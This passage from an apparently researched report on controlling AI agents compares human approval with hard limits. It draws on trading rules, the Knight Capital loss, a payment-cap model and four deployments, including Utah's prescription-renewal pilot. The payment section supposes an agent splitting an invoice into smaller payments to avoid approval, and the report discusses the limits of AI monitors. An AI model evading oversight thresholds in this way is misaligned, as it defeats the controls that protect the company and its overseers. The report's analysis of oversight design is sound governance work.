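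For now, firms mostly use agents cautiously. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) describes an October survey by the Bank of England and the FCA. Of the 105 firms that answered in full, 80% had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. Those firms may not represent the whole sector.

None of this guidance creates a new legal duty to obtain approval, but some of it explains existing duties. IMDA's framework is voluntary. The FSB's decisions are not binding, and Linklaters' *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption* describes the FSB's practices as ones firms can consider adopting. A national supervisor could still use those practices when it asks a bank to justify its controls.

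In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's financial regulator, proposed guidelines on AI risk management that also cover agents. Breaching MAS guidelines isn't an offence, but MAS can consider a firm's compliance when it assesses the firm's risk.

The FCA's page has the most legal force because it concerns binding rules. The FCA holds the firm and its senior managers responsible even if another company supplied the agent. It can fine firms, ban individuals from regulated work and prosecute. Greenberg Traurig's *AI In UK Financial Services* (2026) notes that the FCA doesn't plan new rules for AI and expects firms to apply the existing ones in proportion to their use of AI. The FCA also wants human oversight to be more than a formality. This flexibility lets a firm choose between approval and hard limits, but the firm may not learn that its choice was inadequate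 until something goes wrong.

### Officials' doubts about human review

*Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, May 2026) reported that executives at the Bank of England and the FSB had questioned the use of a "human in the loop", a person who approves an AI system's decisions, as a control. They suggested that keeping overall accountability is more important.

The low catch rates in experiments support their doubts. Accountability gives a bank's managers an incentive to find something better, but they still need a control that can stop a wrong payment.

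The FSB kept approval despite the officials' doubts. The June draft recommends it for large transactions, and the final text puts more weight on human oversight in risky uses. The doubts and these recommendations are compatible if people review a few important actions and other controls handle the rest. For example, the draft suggests that firms with many AI systems may need AI to monitor them and alert people, who remain accountable. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* attributes this advice to the limits of human review at scale.

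However, an AI monitor may miss the same errors as the agent, and its alert comes too late if the payment has already gone through. A fixed limit on payments avoids both problems, but it applies equally to correct and incorrect payments.

### Limits for systems too fast to approve

Securities regulators faced this problem before AI agents based on language models existed. Trading programs can send thousands of orders a second, so nobody can approve each one. The main rules in the US and the EU instead require automatic limits on what a program can send to the market.

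The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, in 2010. It applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give customers access to one. Some brokers had been letting customers' programs send orders straight to the exchange without any checks by the broker. The rule requires brokers to have automated controls that reject an order before it reaches the market if the order:

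- would take the customer or the broker past a preset credit or capital limit
- is outside set limits on price or size
- appears to duplicate another order

The broker must generally keep these controls under its direct and exclusive control, so a customer can't loosen them to complete a trade. Its chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply. The SEC requires "appropriate" limits but leaves the amounts to the broker, which knows its capital and customers.

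MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, has applied since 2018. Its technical standards require firms that trade by algorithm to limit the price, value and volume of each order, and the number of messages their systems send. Systems must also generate alerts within five seconds of a relevant event. Firms must have a "kill functionality" that lets them immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders.

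Another EU control automatically switches a trading system off after a strategy has run a set number of times, and only a designated member of staff can turn it back on. A person can also authorise an order that the limits have blocked, but only for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances, and the firm's risk managers must verify it. People therefore still make decisions, but only about when to make an exception or resume trading.

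Stopping a trading system is a weaker safeguard than limiting its orders in advance. Cancelling unexecuted orders does not reverse completed trades, and someone has to decide to stop the system.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of US shares, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of a fault in its trading software. The SEC's 2013 order against the firm explains how it happened.

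Knight's order router divided customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. While Power Peg was in use, a counter stopped it once it had filled a customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

In July 2012 Knight prepared the router for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting attached to an order, that had once activated an old function called Power Peg. Knight meant to delete Power Peg, but a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked the installation.

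Before the market opened on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that referred to an error with Power Peg. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When trading began at 9:30, orders carrying the flag activated Power Peg on the eighth server. Power Peg had no working counter, so it kept sending new orders after filling the customers' original ones.

Staff tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. That made the problem worse, because orders arriving at those servers then activated Power Peg there too.

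Knight took about 45 minutes to stop the orders. By then, the router had made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks while processing 212 customer orders. The trades involved more than 397 million shares. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. Closing these positions produced the loss. Investors rescued the firm with $400 million a few days later, and it merged with a competitor the next year.

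The average trade was for only about 100 shares, so a limit on the size of each order would have let most orders through. The firm needed a limit on the total. It had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but hadn't connected it to anything that could block orders. The system that displayed the firm's positions relied on people to notice a problem.

The final positions totaled about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times that limit. Knight lost roughly 7% of their value. At the same rate, it would have lost about $140,000 on positions of $2 million.

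A quick halt would have helped much less than a working limit. Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute, so it might still have lost around $50 million if staff had stopped the router after five minutes. This is a rough estimate, because the losses didn't build up evenly.

Rule 15c3-5 was already in force, and Knight had broken it. The SEC fined the firm $12 million in its first case under the rule. A legal duty to have hard limits doesn't guarantee that they work, so a firm has to test whether its systems block orders that exceed them.

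### What carries over to AI agents

Where approval is impossible, the trading rules allow a high level of autonomy and compensate by reducing agency, limiting what the system can do. Safin and Balta recommend this trade-off. A total limit would have contained Knight's loss even before anyone understood Power Peg. The tool fencing described earlier applies the same principle to an agent's tools.

Hard limits work particularly well in trading because firms can measure the danger in money, shares and messages. Many other harms can't be totalled this way. A benefits office could stop its agent from refusing more than 20 claims a day, but each person wrongly refused would still suffer the full consequences, and the limit wouldn't provide the human involvement that data protection law may require.

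### A spending cap and an approval threshold

Suppose a company lets an agent pay its suppliers but requires a person to approve any payment above €1,000. The payment system also adds up each day's payments made without approval and refuses any that would take the total above €5,000.

In the worst case, every unapproved payment is wrong and the company recovers nothing. The maximum unapproved loss in a day is then the smaller of two amounts:

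- the daily cap
- the approval threshold × the number of payments the agent can make

If the agent can make only three payments a day, it can lose at most €3,000 without approval. If it can make five or more, the cap limits the loss to €5,000. The table is for an agent that can make 200 payments a day.

| Controls | Largest unapproved payment | Maximum unapproved loss in a day |
|---|---|---|
| Approval above €1,000, no cap | €1,000 | €200,000 |
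| Cap of €5,000, no approval | €5,000 | €5,000 |
| Approval above €1,000 and cap of €5,000 | €1,000 | €5,000 |

The approval threshold alone has the same weakness as a size limit on Knight's orders, because many small payments can add up to a large loss. At one payment a second, an agent could send 2,700 payments of €1,000 in 45 minutes. The company would lose €2.7 million without anyone receiving a request for approval.

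The cap alone produces the same worst-case total as the two controls together. The threshold still helps, because a single unapproved mistake can then cost at most €1,000 instead of €5,000. It also lets the agent prepare a €20,000 payment for a person to approve, which a cap without an approval route would block.

On the scales used in this report, the agent works at autonomy level 5 for payments below the threshold and level 4 for those above it. Its agency level is 5 for both if the payments are costly to reverse, because the agency scale doesn't account for the amount. An organisation should therefore record the cap alongside the agency level, since the cap can determine whether a mistake is a nuisance or causes a bankruptcy.

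A daily cap also limits the loss only for one day. If the agent starts paying false invoices on Friday evening and nobody notices until Monday morning, it can use four days' allowance and lose €20,000. If the total resets at midnight, the agent can send €5,000 just before and another €5,000 just after. A cap on any 24-hour period prevents this doubling, and a weekly cap would limit the damage from slow detection.

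A single cap has to cover everything that can spend the company's money. Ten agents, each capped at €5,000 a day, could together lose €50,000 a day. Rule 15c3-5 deals with the same problem by requiring limits on each customer's and each broker's total exposure.

An agent could avoid the need for approval by splitting a €3,000 invoice into three payments of €1,000, and still stay within the cap. The company can prevent this by applying the approval threshold to the total that each supplier receives in a week. A fraudster could get around that rule by sending invoices from several invented suppliers, but the cap would still apply. Requiring approval for every new supplier would also make the fraud harder.

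The company also has to decide what happens when the agent reaches the cap. Sending every further payment to a person would make careless approvals more likely. It is probably better to pause the agent and have somebody examine the whole day's payments before switching it back on, much as the EU's trading rules require after too many repeated executions.

None of these controls limits losses from payments that a person wrongly approves. If a reviewer approves a false €20,000 invoice, the company loses four times its daily cap. It could set a second, higher cap on approved payments, or require two people to approve the largest ones.

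In one of IMDA's case studies, Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director authorises a cap on the total bank transfer, equal to base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware then checks every action against the authorisation and blocks anything outside it, so the director makes one decision a month.

A ceiling on the total doesn't ensure that the right people receive the money. If salaries come to €500,000 and the margin is 5%, the agent can't send more than €525,000, but all of it could go to the wrong accounts. The company also needs to restrict where the money can go, for example by letting the agent pay only accounts that a person has already verified.

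## Four deployments placed on the two scales

Few organisations have published a detailed account of how they combine approval steps and hard limits. Four published examples are a system that sorts a public organisation's post, a search tool for public funding, a data engineering agent at ExxonMobil, and a pilot in Utah in which AI renews prescriptions. The consequences of a mistake could range from a letter sent to the wrong office to harm to a patient.

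### Sorting a public organisation's post

The sorting agent that Safin and Balta describe emails each incoming item, with a summary, to the unit it identifies as responsible. The developers connected the agent to the organisation's existing document management system through a restricted interface, which lets it read case records but write only what is needed to classify and send an item. They then added separate tools for extracting text from documents and sending email.

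The email tool raised the agent from agency level 3 to level 4, and the later switch from a checkpoint to escalation moved most items from autonomy level 4 to level 5. The system still writes a justification for every item, including those no expert reviews, so an auditor can look up the stated reason for each choice.

Safin and Balta say this work suits high autonomy because it is repetitive, there is a lot of it, and success is easy to define. Somebody in the receiving unit also reads each item and can notice a mistake. This is partly why the developers decided against write staging after considering it. They would have wanted it if the agent had written directly to an authoritative case record.

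Safin and Balta don't publish the share of items the system escalates or the number that still go astray, so readers can't check whether dropping the checkpoint was safe.

### Can anyone take back an email?

Safin and Balta put the sorter at agency level 4 because they treat a sent email as reversible. In its February study of agents in use, Anthropic counted an email to a customer as irreversible. The disagreement comes partly from who receives the message. The sorter writes to colleagues, who can forward or delete the message, while a company can't control a customer's inbox.

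Even an internal email is only partly reversible, because a misdirected one both delays the message and reveals its contents to the wrong person. A colleague can end the delay by forwarding the message. But if a resident's letter about a psychiatric diagnosis goes to the parking department, the clerk who read it will still know about the diagnosis after forwarding it. Under the GDPR, such a disclosure can count as a data breach even though the letter never left the organisation.

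The delay can also cause harm. The parking department will probably notice a stray letter, but the housing department doesn't know that it should have received one. A request for emergency housing could sit unread for ten days before anyone forwards it.

Safin and Balta's argument about recipients also mixes the two scales. They insist elsewhere that reversibility is a property of the action, whoever authorises it. A recipient who is likely to spot a mistake raises the catch rate, which is a good reason to accept more autonomy, but the disclosure is still just as hard to undo.

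A fairer classification would put ordinary items at agency level 4 and items with sensitive personal data at level 5. The organisation could bring many of the sensitive items back to level 4 by emailing a link to the document, since it could withdraw access before anyone opened the link. It could also restrict the email tool to the addresses of internal units, which would keep a mistake from reaching an outsider.

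### Eligibility rules that nobody signs off

Safin and Balta's funding matcher helps individuals, small organisations and community groups search thousands of public programmes without needing legal expertise. In one step, an agent writes eligibility rules to a database without anyone approving each rule. This step is at agency level 4 and autonomy level 5.

The rules run in a sandbox, so a badly written one can't reach outside systems. When someone searches, a geographic service converts postcodes and place names into standard identifiers. Neither control checks whether a rule matches the programme's criteria.

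Suppose a programme funds projects that are in rural areas or run by volunteers, but the agent writes "and" instead of "or" in the eligibility rule. The matcher then rejects every volunteer group in a city and every paid project in the countryside. It doesn't warn them, because it warns applicants only when it can't reach a verdict, and this rule always produces one. The applicants have checked their profiles, but the profiles are correct and the error is in the rule.

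An overly generous rule does less lasting damage than an overly strict one. Someone wastes hours applying, but the funder's rejection exposes the error. People whom a rule wrongly excludes may never hear of the programme, so they don't know there is anything to complain about. This gets worse as the number of rules grows. With 3,000 programmes and an error in 1% of the rules, every search would run against 30 wrong rules, although most would concern programmes the applicant didn't need.

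Safin and Balta class these writes as reversible, but when they compare their two examples they refer to the risk of "irreversible rule generation". Someone can correct a wrong rule in minutes, which fully undoes the mistake if nobody has searched yet, but the correction comes too late for an applicant who has already missed a deadline because of it. The write is therefore at agency level 4 until an applicant relies on the rule, and effectively at level 5 afterwards.

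Before the first search, while no applicant is waiting, the organisation could test each draft rule on a few invented applicants whose eligibility a person has worked out, and only then publish it. An invented volunteer group in a city would expose the mistake in the example. At ten minutes a rule, testing 3,000 rules would take 500 hours, so a small team might start with the most popular programmes. The organisation could also save past searches, rerun them after each correction, and write to anyone whose results had changed.

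Safin and Balta report no error rate for the rules and no trial with applicants. They show how a designer might reason about the matcher, but not that the matcher works or that leaving out the sign-off was safe.

### ExxonMobil's two ratings

At ExxonMobil, a review process determines how much autonomy an agent gets. Zheng and colleagues rate capability from C1 to C5 and allowed autonomy from A1 to A5.

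| Step | Capability: what the agent can do | Allowed autonomy: what the company lets it do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognise patterns or return a result on request | Perform a single task when a person calls it |
| 2 | Reason well enough to advise | Advise, while people take every action |
| 3 | Plan and use tools to complete a task that a person has defined | Carry out a workflow under supervision |
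| 4 | Plan and complete open-ended work towards a goal | Pursue a goal within set limits, without approval for each action |
| 5 | Run a whole operation, monitoring it and adapting | Make decisions under a policy, without routine human intervention |

Allowed autonomy doesn't match the five autonomy levels exactly. Either approval or reversibility is enough for A3, so it includes agents at autonomy level 4 and some at level 5. A4 and A5 are both at autonomy level 5 and differ mainly in how much the company delegates.

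Reviewers rate the agent's capability first, and the rating sets a ceiling on its autonomy. A C4 agent, for example, can't go above A4. They then ask whether the risk is acceptable, considering the possible impact, whether people can reverse the agent's actions, who is accountable and what safeguards exist. If the risk is too high, they consider a lower autonomy level. An application that is too risky even at A1 has to be redesigned or abandoned.

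The ceiling is hard to defend for simple agents. A program that only recognises patterns, such as a spam filter, is C1, which limits it to A1, where a person must call it for each task. Few offices would want someone to start a spam filter for every message. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that a less capable system may get more freedom if its scope is narrow enough. Their ceiling makes more sense for open-ended work, where an agent that can't plan would soon run into problems.

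The procedure also depends heavily on how a company decides whether a risk is acceptable. ExxonMobil uses questionnaires and trained advisers from an AI review process it had already run for two years. Another company would have to supply its own standard, so two companies could follow the same procedure and give the same agent different levels.

### Why the data engineering agent needs approval

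ExxonMobil's data engineering agent finds and repairs gaps in the sensor data that staff use to monitor drilling. When a user asks it to do this, a supervising agent calls one sub-agent to locate the gaps, another to read the job logs for the cause, and a third to start a job that fills in the missing data.

Each sub-agent is C3 on its own, but Zheng and colleagues rate the whole system C4 because together the sub-agents pursue a goal through several stages. Rating only the parts would have understated what the system can do, and a company could make that mistake with any agent that delegates.

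The company allows the agent to operate at A3, where a person monitors the results, approves consequential actions and can step in or reverse them. This corresponds to level 4 on both the agency and autonomy scales. The system passes the user's identity through to each tool, limits how many times the agents can loop, and keeps logs that nobody can alter. The developers kept each sub-agent's chain of reasoning to three or four steps because current models are less reliable over longer ones.

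Zheng and colleagues considered it safe to let the agent act, partly because staff can check its output against the source data and reverse its repairs. They rejected A4 because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other systems, waste computing power or lower data quality without anyone noticing. The company was also unwilling to delegate that much control over a system its production depends on, however capable the agent was.

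A repair may lower quality without anyone noticing, which weakens the claim that repairs are reversible. Staff can reverse a bad repair only after they notice it, and by then engineers may have relied on the data. Approval before the job starts is therefore the more important protection, though it works only if the supervisor looks closely enough to recognise a bad repair.

ExxonMobil rated its adviser for oil and gas engineers, which recommends well equipment, C3 but kept it at A2. The adviser reads drawings, calculates equipment sizes and searches the about 20,000 unstructured field reports that engineers have to review each year. Staff have no independent record against which to check its conclusions, as they do for the data agent's repairs, and acting on a wrong conclusion can be irreversible. The company gave less autonomy where errors were harder to detect and undo, as the coupling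 between the two scales would predict.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the two systems demonstrate the scheme's effectiveness. The systems do show that a large company can apply the scheme, but the paper gives no error rates, no count of repairs that supervisors rejected and no comparison with another level of autonomy. It also does not establish whether different teams would give the same system the same ratings.

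### Prescription renewals in Utah

The Utah pilot has the best public record of the four because the state has published the contract and much of the argument about it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lets Doctronic, a telehealth company, use AI to authorise 30-, 60- or 90-day renewals of prescriptions that a clinician has already written. The AI can't start a new drug or change a treatment plan. Although it is titled a draft, the parties signed the contract in October 2025 for 12 months, with one possible extension of up to a year.

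State law doesn't normally allow this, but the state's licensing division agreed not to enforce certain rules against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to their agreement. Federal law doesn't allow it either, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it won't intervene. Regulators therefore relaxed the legal limit on autonomy before they knew whether the AI was good enough, so that they could collect evidence.

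A patient proves their identity and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or an old label. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacies' dispensing records, and sends the case to a physician if it finds a newer prescription that differs, for example in dose. It then asks about the patient's condition, side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it approves the renewal for the patient's pharmacy. Otherwise it sends the case to a physician. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician.

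The main limit on the AI's agency is that it may renew only the drugs and combinations on a list of 192. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) explains that the list leaves out controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Clinicians who reviewed the list for the state before launch also had several riskier drugs removed.

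The claim about laboratory monitoring is doubtful, because the same memo notes that kidney tests are relevant to renewing metformin, a diabetes drug on the list, and proposes a blood test for patients on chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug also on the list.

Sending a prescription renewal is best classed as agency level 5 because nobody can undo a dose the patient has taken, although a pharmacy can cancel a renewal the patient hasn't collected. The pilot starts at autonomy level 4, with a physician approving each renewal, and the agreement allows level 5 later.

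### What the system can't see

Agency includes what an agent can read, and Doctronic's AI can read less about a patient than the patient's regular doctor could. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lists what a dispensing record may lack, including laboratory results, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses and notes from recent visits. A pharmacy record may also still show a drug as active after a hospital has stopped it. The office concedes in its memo that this information matters most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot covers.

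More agency would make this system safer. The usual advice to reduce agency as autonomy rises is meant to limit the damage an agent can do, and it can mislead when applied to information the agent needs. Access to the full health record would create a privacy risk but also let the AI catch cases it can't recognise now.

The state considered requiring Doctronic to obtain the full record or give the patient a free video appointment. It instead recommended that the company only encourage these steps and record why patients decline them. By one estimate, 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and a requirement could exclude the people who most need another way to renew a prescription. The memo adds that pharmacists and telehealth doctors already renew drugs on limited information, and that researchers have linked missed medication to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States.

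These are good reasons to compare the AI with the care people actually get, which may be a long wait or no renewal at all. But the memo acknowledges that a pharmacist talks with the patient face to face and may know them. The doctor who first prescribed the drug may not catch an error either, because Doctronic doesn't alert them to a renewal (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2026). They would have to see it in the patient's updated medication history.

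### Raising autonomy in stages

Doctronic's agreement raises autonomy in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | Physician review | Autonomy level |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Before each renewal goes to the pharmacy | 4 |
| Two | Next 1,000 | After each renewal | 5, or 4 for escalated cases |
| Three | Everyone after that | A monthly sample of 5–10% of renewals | 5, or 4 for escalated cases |

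Starting with full review lets an organisation measure an AI system's errors while somebody can still stop them. Reviewing more cases lets it detect rarer errors. If physicians found no serious error in 250 patients' renewals, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. After 1,250 patients with no serious error, the upper limit would be about 0.24%. That many cases would be enough to reveal a common fault but too few to rule out a rare, deadly one.

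The 250 patients in Phase One are also spread over the drug list's 192 entries, an average of 1.3 per entry, so the AI could finish the phase without having renewed some of the drugs. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* describes a stricter requirement, in which physicians review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. That would total 2,250 prescriptions across the list's nine classes, but the signed agreement counts 250 patients in total.

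In Phase Two, the physician reviews a renewal after it has gone out. Because the supply lasts 90 days, a physician who spots a slowly developing problem within days can stop most of the harm, but the review comes too late to prevent an immediate dangerous reaction.

Phase Three would detect a new problem slowly. If the AI handled 1,000 renewals a month and got 1% wrong, a sample of 50 would contain no errors about 60% of the time, and a sample of 100 about 37% of the time.

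The agreement's most serious gap is that it sets no pass mark. It lists the rates that Doctronic must measure, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but not the values that would justify the next phase. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials promise that the AI will advance only after it proves consistently safe. They will have to decide what counts as safe after seeing the results, when a disappointing figure is easier to explain away. Their promise would be more convincing if they fixed in advance a pass mark for each class of drug and a result that would send the pilot back a phase.

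Doctronic also plans to update the system regularly and use clinical outcomes in its training. The AI that reaches Phase Three could therefore differ from the one physicians checked in Phase One. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that Michelle Mello of Stanford has raised a similar concern about "scope creep", in which a company changes an accepted tool without the scrutiny it first received. A large enough change should restart the count of reviewed patients.

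Utah has since used the same staged approach for other companies. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes a pilot by Nolla Health, whose AI has written new acne prescriptions since October. A physician reviews prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they are issued, reviews those for the next 400 weekly after they are issued, and then checks at least 10% each month. Nolla reaches autonomy level 5 sooner than Doctronic, but it can prescribe only eight creams and gels, whose likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. This is a reasonable trade-off between the two scales, although reviewing prescriptions for 100 patients can't rule out a serious error rate of 3%.

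August AI, another company with a renewal pilot, must get written approval from regulators before it reduces human oversight. FOX 13 News' *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that the company's list has about 148 drugs and that it will begin with the less risky ones. The approval requirement and the lower-risk start both improve on an agreement whose phases depend on the number of patients.

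### The first five months

In May the state released results from Doctronic's first five months, all from Phase One. TechTarget reports them as percentages, which are converted below to counts per 1,000 requests.

| AI's choice | Physician's opinion | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 655 |
| Renew | Wanted more information, such as a laboratory result | 65 |
| Escalate | Agreed | 193 |
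| Escalate | Found it overcautious | 87 |

Escalation worked fairly well by this measure. Physicians thought that 258 of the 1,000 requests needed more than an automatic renewal, and the AI had escalated 193 of them, or 75%. It escalated 28% of all requests, so choosing the same number at random would have caught only about 28% of those cases. By contrast, the coding agents described earlier could barely distinguish their successes from their failures.

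At autonomy level 5, the other 65 renewals would have gone to the pharmacy. Many would probably have been harmless. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents, and Doctronic's analyses rated the disagreements up to then as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. Doctors also disagree with each other, and the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they do with one another.

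However, the physicians based their opinions on the information the AI had gathered. If it failed to ask about a recent hospital stay, the reviewer might not have known to ask either. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* also notes that the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians and that the sample was small. The state has since started an independent evaluation.

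Doctronic's physicians questioned 9% of the proposed renewals, so they weren't approving them automatically. But only a test with planted errors would show how many dangerous renewals they would stop.

The results also show why an organisation should test an agent on the job it will do. In its application, Doctronic cited its own study of 500 urgent-care cases, in which the AI's and the clinician's treatment plans matched 99.2% of the time. In the pilot, physicians agreed with only 91% of the AI's proposed renewals. The two figures measure different things, but a state that had relied on the company's study could have expected far fewer disagreements.

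### Objections to the pilot

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after it was in place. In April, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter calling on the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing and the AI office refused the next day, saying that a physician still reviewed every renewal. That is a good answer for Phase One, but it doesn't address the later phases, when physicians would no longer approve renewals in advance.

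Other critics focused on those phases. The American College of Physicians urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals until independent evidence shows they are safe and effective. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, objected that human review would become occasional instead of continuous.

Doctronic's terms of service posed another problem, since they denied any liability for malpractice and capped a claim at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The state's May memo proposed removing the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for renewals. The company's liability matters more as autonomy rises. In the later phases, a renewal still carries a clinician's name, but the agreement protects that clinician from certain disciplinary action if they relied on the AI and had no contact with the patient. An injured patient would then need to be able to hold the company responsible.

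The objections also led the state to reduce the AI's agency. Members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards had questioned several drugs on the list, and the memo proposed removing flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms. For three drugs that prevent blood clots, it proposed questions about bleeding before each renewal, a first supply of only 30 days and a physician visit after about 90 days. The state's slides show that one drug was removed, while HealthDay reports two.

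According to Fierce Healthcare's report, written after the May results, the pilot was still in Phase One. The published results therefore support using the AI as an assistant to a physician who approves each renewal, but they don't yet show how it performs at autonomy level 5.

### Measurement and judgement

The table gives each deployment's position with the corrections argued for above. For the funding matcher, it covers only the step that writes rules.

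| Deployment | Agency level | Autonomy level | Main controls | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post sorter | 4, or 5 for sensitive items | 5, or 4 when confidence is low | Fenced access to records, escalation | Accuracy improved, but no figures |
| Funding matcher | 4, then 5 once applicants rely on a rule | 5 | Sandbox for the rules | None |
| ExxonMobil data agent | 4 | 4 | Approval, short chains of steps, logs | Reasons for the design, but no figures |
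| Utah renewals | 5 | 4 in Phase One, 5 planned | Drug list, escalation, physician review | Physicians agreed with 91% of proposed renewals |

Only two of the choices about autonomy relied on measurements. The public organisation dropped its checkpoint because its classifier had become more accurate, and Utah is collecting physicians' decisions before it lets the AI act alone. ExxonMobil chose A3 by judgement, as the matcher's designers did when they left out the sign-off. Utah also uses judgement to set the number of patients in each phase and to decide whether to advance.

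Every limit on agency rested on judgement too. Developers decided which records the sorter could write to, and clinicians decided which drugs were safe enough for the list. Relying on judgement is sometimes unavoidable. Utah, for example, couldn't have waited for enough patients to be harmed by flecainide before removing it.

Other judgements would be easy to test. The public organisation could count the items its units forward to each other, and ExxonMobil could record how often supervisors reject a repair. The matcher's designers could have a person check 100 rules against the original criteria. If five were wrong, they would know that a typical search runs against scores of faulty rules and that nobody had been able to notice.
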